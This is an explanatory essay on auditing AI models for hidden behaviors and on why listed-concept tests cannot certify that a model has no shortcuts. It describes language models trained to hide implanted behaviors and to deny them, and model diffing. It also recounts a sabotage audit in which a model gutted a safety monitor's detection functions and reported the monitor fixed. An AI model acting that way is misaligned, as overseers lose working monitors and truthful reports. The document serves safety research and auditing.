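An auditing game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

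Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways. Transcript models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document models learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behavior. At first, the document models described their hidden behavior on about 51% of test prompts, and the transcript models on about 9%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stronger method. The stronger one reduced both rates to about 2% or less.

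The investigator agent in these experiments ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This rule is generous because a list of ten common faults could easily include flattery even if the agent had learned nothing. An agent that guessed without contacting the model would give a useful baseline.

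The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
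| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction meant to make its answers more honest.

User sampling worked especially well for the model that favors Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely found this behavior by chatting, and none of the tools that use the model's activations helped. With user sampling on many generated prompts, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one document model and 14 of 16 on one transcript model. When the model had to write as a user, it wrote as people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then posed as researchers from different companies and noticed the difference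 in the model's responses. The agent didn't need to think of Anthropic in advance, because it got the hypothesis from the model's output.

The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document models with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on transcript models with the stronger training. On those transcript models, nine of the 12 added tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

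The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, worked much better on document models than on transcript models. It reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two kinds of document model. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups are equally large, so it averaged only about 31% on the transcript models.

Sparse autoencoders had been important in the earlier game but helped little here. One exception was a document model that expresses scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 runs without extra tools and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. But the features weren't essential, since the agent succeeded in 15 runs with text completion on generated prompts.

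The way the agent received the features may partly explain the weak results. The tool collected them from 50 generic prompts, which might not activate a feature tied to one unusual situation. It also discarded, as presumed noise, positions in the text where the strongest features had no common theme. This made the output easier to read but could also have removed evidence of a behavior without an obvious theme.

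### Evidence that the agent could not use

Some tools produced good evidence of a behavior when tested alone but did not make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Another version of the tool, with generated prompts, reliably revealed some behaviors. On those behaviors, the agent with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The generated prompts seem to help mainly because they replace work that the agent could have done but didn't.

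Other tools distracted the agents. Petri's default instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries improved detection of models that defer to users who are wrong, from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but reduced detection of models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, from 60 to 37. Honesty steering also caused false leads, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

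Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. Another model becomes far peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

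In terms of the four steps of detection, these tools had isolated something relevant, but the agent failed to name it. A stronger language model would probably be better at naming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far behind the best models of late 2026. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents improve.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor can also find candidates without asking the model any questions. Developers often make a specialised language model by further training a general one, called the base model. This further training is called fine-tuning. If the auditor has both models, the differences between them may reveal what the specialised model learned during fine-tuning.

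Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two models give to each possible next token $v$ after a piece of text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x) .$$

For each piece of text, they list the 100 or so tokens whose scores increased most. They then rank the tokens by how many of these lists include them.

For example, suppose a text ends with "The weather today is". The base model gives "sunny" a score of 9.0 and "chocolate" a score of 1.0, and the fine-tuned model gives them 9.1 and 3.5. The fine-tuned model is still about 270 times as likely to write "sunny" ($e^{9.1 - 3.5}$), so an auditor reading its answers would notice nothing. But the score for "chocolate" has risen by 2.5 and the score for "sunny" by only 0.1. If this happens in thousands of unrelated texts, "chocolate" rises to the top of the ranking.

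Kocher and colleagues tried this on a replica of the auditing game's model that other researchers had built with Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "aluminum", which fits a supposed preference for giving the atomic numbers of chemical elements.

These tokens give an auditor a good start, but they identify subjects rather than behaviors. The bias behind "Kotlin" is that reward models supposedly penalise one feature of the language, and an auditor would still have to discover this. Kocher and colleagues also had the list of biases when they matched "math" and "Tech" to it. With 52 biases on so many subjects, some common words will match by chance, and comparing random tokens with the same list would show how many.

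This method needs no list of concepts, but the choice of text can also limit what it finds. The researchers found a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers when they used Spanish or multilingual text, and a bias towards writing probabilities as odds when they used mathematics problems. An auditor who used only general English text could miss both.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two other comparisons on the AuditBench models. One subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and keeps only the strongest direction of the difference. It did much better than earlier methods on document models but stayed near the baseline on transcript models. The other amplifies the differences between the two models' token scores during writing, and performed about as well. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the base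 model.

Comparing a model with its base helps most when the unwanted behavior makes up much of the difference between them. It would help the engineer with the arthritis network very little. Even if her network started from one trained on everyday photographs, everything it learned about knees would be new, so the difference would include both bone spurs and the hospital tag. The comparison also can't reveal a fault that the base model already had.

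### Tests that include harmless models

Like SAIA's benchmark, AuditBench includes no faultless models, so it can't measure false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested three language models as auditors. Each audited eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with harmless fine-tuning, 20 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at giving the harmful models high risk scores, but it also flagged some harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 72B rated the harmless models as low risk but failed to detect the harmful ones. OpenAI's o3 fell in between.

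In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on five versions of a Claude model. It trained three to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it. The other two were harmless. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

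The researcher classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The agent's own reports and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this information when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The two harmless models also behaved oddly in many conversations, so the saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. The averages would have been enough if the saboteurs had been compared with the normal public version of the model, which misbehaved less. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

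This is encouraging evidence about open sabotage, though five models are a small sample. The researcher knew what kind of fault to look for and could skip oddities unrelated to sabotage. An auditor without that knowledge would have to decide which of the many strange transcripts mattered.

### Implanted and natural behaviors

An auditor in an auditing game has a reason to keep looking after the first few hours, because there is probably something to find. In AuditBench, the agent also knows that someone implanted the behavior and that a short description will count as a correct answer. However, a fault that arises accidentally in ordinary training may have no short description.

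An implanted behavior can also leave traces that a natural one would not. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, earlier work found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's activations. Text completion may have succeeded on document models for a related reason. Those models had recently learned from 40,000 documents about one behavior, and making them continue raw text may bring out pieces of those documents. If a behavior came from many unrelated examples scattered through the training data, there would be no such documents to bring out.

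In other respects, the games may underestimate auditors. Llama had faults before the researchers added any, and an agent gets no credit for reporting one of those original faults. People can also spend weeks on an important model and combine tools that AuditBench tested separately.

Audits also find behaviors that nobody implanted. While testing Claude 4, Anthropic's agent found what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations between copies of the model drift towards spiritual themes. But nobody knows how many natural behaviors Claude 4 has, so such discoveries can't give a success rate.

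### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Developers now rely on audits of this kind when they judge whether a model is safe to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely in its models. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model has aims or tendencies its developers did not intend. The audit is one of four grounds for this claim, along with experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behavior, and the way the company trained these models. Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

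Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. The company says it raised the rating because it is less certain after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument about misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk is low, but they call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

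The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not audit the models itself. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

They agree that the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and give less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. This argument doesn't require an auditor to have found every hidden behavior, but it will weaken as models become more capable.

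## Why a finite list of tested concepts cannot certify that no shortcut remains

Testing a list of concepts, however long, cannot show that a model has no shortcuts left, because the model may rely on a feature that is not on the list. Even a complete list of the features it uses would not show which of them will keep predicting the label in other settings.

### Zero sensitivity to every tested concept

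Suppose the engineer tests her network for two suspected shortcuts, portable X-ray machines and the patient's sex. In the layer she examines, the concept vectors are $(1, 0, 0)$ for portable machines and $(0, 1, 0)$ for sex, and the third unit responds to the hospital tag. The score for severe arthritis is

$$f(x) = 0 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2 + 2 \cdot x_3 .$$

The gradient is $(0, 0, 2)$ for every X-ray, so the derivative along each tested vector is zero. The audit correctly shows that the score does not depend on portable machines or sex, but the score depends only on the tag, which the audit did not test.

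Larger layers leave more room for a shortcut that the tested concepts miss. A set of $k$ concept vectors spans at most $k$ dimensions, so a layer with $d$ units has at least $d - k$ independent directions perpendicular to all of them. With 100 concepts and 2,048 units, there are at least 1,948 such directions.

In principle, the engineer could test as many independent vectors as there are units. If the derivative is zero along three independent vectors in a three-unit layer, the gradient must be zero. But a nonzero derivative can still point to the wrong feature, as it did with the bone-spur vector computed from tagged X-rays.

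### One dataset with two possible explanations

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that training data alone may not determine which feature is stable, meaning that its connection with the label stays the same everywhere. Their example has two yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label:

| Features that agree with the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only the first | 11.25% |
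| Only the second | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

The first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85% of the time. The data come in equal parts from two sources, but nothing marks which example came from which. Two different processes could have produced them:

- The label follows the first feature, with 25% noise in every source. The second feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
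- The label follows the second feature, with 15% noise in every source. The first feature agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Both processes give exactly the shares in the table, so no method can tell them apart using only the pooled data. Lin and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the unstable feature is related to the label.

They also built both versions as image datasets of handwritten digits in two colours, with shape as the first feature and colour as the second. In the test images, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows the test accuracy of several training methods.

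| Training method | Label follows shape | Label follows colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, which receives the source of each image | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Ordinary training reached about 86% accuracy on the training images in both versions, so that figure did not show the difference between them. EIIL did well on one version because its built-in assumptions happened to fit that version.

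The engineer has information that these methods lacked. She knows a hospital tag is not a sign of arthritis, so she can reject the tag once she finds it. Medical knowledge helps less with some other features. In eye photographs, for example, more visible choroidal vessels raised the score for male sex, but nobody knows whether they reflect sex or the particular people in the dataset.

Knowing the source of each image also helps. In the first process, shape agrees with the label equally often in both sources, but colour agrees with it more often in one than in the other. Lin and colleagues show that other information, such as the time or place of each observation, can sometimes serve the same purpose. As with validation at a second hospital, this works only if the shortcut's relationship to the label differs across the groups.

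In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Ali Alavi gives a short proof that no classifier can do well under both explanations. The two explanations give opposite answers for every X-ray on which bone spurs and the tag disagree. For example, an X-ray with spurs and no tag shows arthritis if bone spurs are the stable feature, but not if the tag is. Any answer is right under exactly one explanation, so the classifier's accuracies on these X-rays under the two explanations add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or lower.

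### Adding up the shortcuts that remain

Alavi also works out what happens when a developer removes some shortcuts but not others. In his simplified model, each image has one valid feature, called the core, and several shortcuts. Each feature either agrees or disagrees with the label, and the features are independent of each other once the label is known. If a feature agrees with the label a share $u$ of the time, its salience is the log-odds

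$$s = \ln\frac{u}{1-u} .$$

With unlimited data, each feature's influence on the predictions of logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) equals its salience. A developer can remove a shortcut by editing the training images so that the shortcut appears equally often with both labels. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is zero.

Now take a group of images in which the core agrees with the label. The group's margin is

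$$M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j - \sum_{\text{reversed}} s_j ,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that the developer has not removed. The classifier gets the group right only if $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives a salience of 2.20, and an unnamed shortcut agrees 95% of the time, which gives 2.94. When the shortcut reverses, the margin is about −0.75, so the classifier is wrong even if the developer has removed every named shortcut. Ordinary test data don't reveal the problem, because the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree and is therefore right 95% of the time, compared with 90% using the core alone.

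Under the same rule, a partial list is enough if the core's salience is greater than the total salience of the remaining shortcuts, because the classifier then gets every group right. A core that agrees with the label 99% of the time has a salience of 4.60 and would outweigh the unnamed shortcut in the example. But to rely on this, a developer would need an upper limit on the total salience of shortcuts that nobody has identified. That total includes weak shortcuts. Three that each agree with the label only 70% of the time have a combined salience of 2.54, enough to outweigh a core that agrees with it 90% of the time.

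### Why removing a shortcut can make some errors worse

Suppose the network also uses a named shortcut, whether the X-ray was taken at the bedside, which agrees with the label 85% of the time (a salience of 1.73). The table shows the margins before and after the developer removes this shortcut, with the tag still unnamed.

| Group | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree with the label | 6.88 | 5.14 |
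| Only the bedside shortcut is reversed | 3.41 | 5.14 |
| Only the tag is reversed | 0.99 | −0.75 |
| Both are reversed | −2.48 | −0.75 |

The network used to classify patients with a reversed tag correctly because the bedside shortcut and the core features together outweighed the tag. Without the bedside shortcut, it misclassifies them. Researchers call this the Whac-a-Mole effect.

The worst case still improves, from −2.48 to −0.75. In the model, the worst group is always the one in which every remaining shortcut is reversed, so removing any shortcut takes a negative term out of that group's margin and cannot lower its accuracy.

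Deep networks don't have to follow this rule, but Alavi found the same pattern in them. In one experiment, both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Removing the background shortcut lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photographs in which only the watermark was reversed. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

Another experiment more closely resembles an audit with an incomplete list. Alavi added eight shortcuts to photographs of cats and dogs and removed four of them by training on edited images.

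| Test images | Ordinary training | Four shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the training data | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Some of the four removed shortcuts reversed | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Some of the other four reversed | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| All of the other four reversed | 17.0% | 0.0% |

An auditor whose list contained only the first four shortcuts would have seen perfect results, even though the network had become much more vulnerable to the other four.

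### A certificate for a list of edits

For a finished classifier of any design, Alavi offers a certificate that puts an upper limit on its error rate under certain changes. The engineer first chooses some kinds of edit, such as erasing the side marker or changing the exposure. A validator, which can be a program, accepts the edited X-rays that still seem to show the same signs of arthritis. An expert then checks a sample of the accepted edits to estimate how often the validator is wrong. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

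$$\text{err}_Q \le \widehat{\text{err}} + \varepsilon_1 + \max_t \frac{\widehat{\Gamma}_t + \varepsilon_2}{1 - \bar{\delta}_t} .$$

Here $\widehat{\text{err}}$ is the error rate on a sample of ordinary X-rays, $\widehat{\Gamma}_t$ is the share of accepted edits of kind $t$ that change the prediction, and $\bar{\delta}_t$ is an upper limit on the share of accepted edits that altered the signs of disease. The other two terms allow for sampling error. With $\tau$ kinds of edit, $n$ ordinary X-rays and $n$ accepted edits of each kind, they are

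$$\varepsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2n}}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3\tau/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

Suppose the engineer uses two kinds of edit and sets $\alpha$ to 0.05. Her network is wrong on 8% of ordinary X-rays, and neither kind of edit changes more than 3% of its predictions. The expert finds no bad edits among 50 of each kind, so $\bar{\delta}_t$ is 0.091.

| $n$ | $\varepsilon_1$ | $\varepsilon_2$ | Upper limit on the error rate |
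|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 33.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 18.3% |
| 20,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 13.5% |

The limit holds for any mixture $Q$ of ordinary X-rays and X-rays with one of these edits. The engineer must calculate the limit from data that was not used to train the network or choose the edits.

The certificate also assumes that the validator's decisions on valid edits don't depend on the content of the X-ray. If the validator tends to reject valid edits that change the network's prediction, the network will look more stable than it is. In a simulation, the limit held in all 200 trials when the assumption was true. It also held when the validator rejected half of the valid edits that changed a prediction, but it failed in 98% of trials when the validator rejected 90% of them.

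It does not cover combinations of edits. In the same simulation, the error rate was 32.5% after reversing one shortcut and 28% after reversing another, but 100% after reversing both. The additive rule explains how this can happen. With a core at 90% and two shortcuts at 95%, reversing one shortcut leaves a margin of 2.20, while reversing both gives −3.69. An auditor who edits one feature at a time would see no prediction change in this example.

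The hospital tag is outside the scope too, unless one of the edits changes it. The engineer could get the same limit of 18.3% whether or not the network relies on the tag.

### What an automated search missed

A program could extend the list by proposing edits itself. Alavi's program takes the images that a classifier gets wrong or that are difficult for it, and compares them with the images it classifies correctly and most confidently. One model captions both groups, and CLIP measures how well various words match each image. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, which the program tests by editing images.

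In the first run on five datasets, the program confirmed the known shortcuts on four, judged by keywords that Alavi had fixed in advance. This count accepts plurals, such as "watermarks" for "watermark". If plurals are excluded, the count falls to two. The result is good for a search that starts without a list of candidates, but the failures show how a search can exclude a shortcut before it begins.

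In the celebrity photographs, gender predicts blond hair. The part of the program that summarises captions never named gender, because its prompt excluded the identity of the main object, which in these photographs is a person. The program still found gender by comparing CLIP scores, but the image editor could not reliably change a person's gender and nothing else. In the first run, the program tested the hypothesis that difficult photographs more often showed a man. The hypothesis passed, but an automatic audit then rejected it because 11 of 33 edits seemed to have changed the hair colour or the person. The program kept a hypothesis about beards instead.

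Alavi also tried the method on text, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers for this task often rely on how many words the two sentences share. The program didn't propose word overlap in any run. It counted words and phrases within single sentences, which can't reveal a relation between two sentences, and the language model that read the pairs didn't identify the overlap either. The word counts showed that sentences with "no" were unusually common among confident predictions of contradiction, but the language model mostly turned such evidence into descriptions of style.

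A search that learns from a classifier's errors also needs the classifier to make some. For the dog photographs where the program's hypotheses missed the location, the classifier had made at most five errors per breed on the images available for the search. If the engineer's X-rays include no patients for whom the tag is misleading, her network may make no errors that reveal its reliance on the tag.

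Whether the program finds a shortcut also depends on how it tests its hypotheses. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, an earlier version looked for edits that changed the predicted class. It found nothing in three of five runs, even with all eight shortcuts on its list, because the other shortcuts kept the prediction the same. When the program measured the change in the classifier's score instead, it found all eight in every run.

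### Testing many concepts together

The variance decomposition ICON measures how much of a layer's activity the listed concepts leave unexplained. In simulations by Rane and colleagues, its error near the output was about the same with 100 concepts as with five, and it became stable with only about 250 annotated images. An auditor can therefore include every concept with available labels.

ICON can also produce useful evidence about a concept on the list. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%.

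However, a small unexplained share does not rule out an unlisted shortcut. ICON includes the correct label among the listed items, so the effect of anything related to the label can be attributed to the label itself. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the tag is present and −1 if it is not, and the tag agrees with a balanced label 95% of the time. The correlation between output and label is 0.90, so the label explains 81% of the variance and leaves 19% unexplained. A network that relies on a valid sign with the same 95% agreement would give the same figures.

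The engineer would learn more by changing the audit data. The label would explain almost none of the first network's output on X-rays from a hospital where the tag appears at random. ICON measures how much of the variation in a particular set of images the listed concepts and the label explain.

### Completeness scores

Another approach is to measure whether a set of concepts contains enough information to reproduce a model's performance. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a completeness score as

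$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}} .$$

$A_{\text{concepts}}$ is the model's accuracy when a layer's activations are discarded and only the strength of each concept is kept. A small network reconstructs the activations from these strengths, and the rest of the original model makes predictions from the reconstruction. If the original model is 90% accurate, guessing gives 50% and the concepts alone give 82%, the score is 0.8.

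A set of concepts can have high TCAV scores and still be incomplete. Yeh and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model answers "yes" if an odd number of independent features are present. An auditor who knows every feature but one can still predict the answer no better than chance, and the completeness score is 0. A low completeness score shows that something is missing, but not whether it is one concept or many.

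A high score means that the listed concepts carry enough information to match the model's accuracy on the tested X-rays, but not that the model uses them. Suppose bone spurs and the tag always occur together in the engineer's X-rays, and her network uses only the tag. The concept "bone spur" is then enough to reconstruct the activations for the tag, so it gets a score of 1 even though the network does not use bone spurs.

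Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove a guarantee for concepts that a program discovers in the activations. An encoder turns the activations into concept values, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them. If the later layers amplify any change by at most a factor $L$, then

$$\text{incompleteness} \le \text{output error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error} .$$

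The output error measures how much the model's output changes when it is computed from the rebuilt activations. Incompleteness is the smallest error that any function of the concept values could achieve. If $L$ is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.05, neither the output error nor the incompleteness can exceed 0.1.

All three are root-mean-square errors over one chosen distribution of inputs, so a large error on rare images can have little effect on them. Suppose one X-ray in 10,000 has a tag, and the concepts don't capture the tag at all. If this changes the score by 10 on tagged X-rays and by nothing on the others, the output error is $\sqrt{10^2 / 10{,}000} = 0.1$, which is within the guarantee.

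A set of concepts can also easily satisfy the guarantee without explaining anything. If every unit in the layer counts as a concept, the reconstruction is perfect and the set is complete, but someone still has to work out what the 2,048 units represent and which of them are valid.

### Random tests without a list

The engineer can avoid concepts altogether by testing the network on randomly chosen X-rays. If it makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is

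$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} .$$

This gives 5.8% for 50 trials and about 1% for 300. Unlike the concept-based methods, it covers errors from every shortcut, named or not, but only for the distribution the X-rays came from.

Suppose the network misses every severe case without a tag, and such cases make up 0.5% of X-rays at the referral hospital. A random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them. In that case, the engineer would correctly conclude that the error rate there is probably below 1%. But the same network would miss every severe case at a hospital that doesn't use the tag.

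Lowering the limit on the error rate to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without an error, and a language model's hidden behavior could depend on a phrase that appears in far less than 0.01% of conversations. A fault that someone planted on purpose can be even harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible in general.
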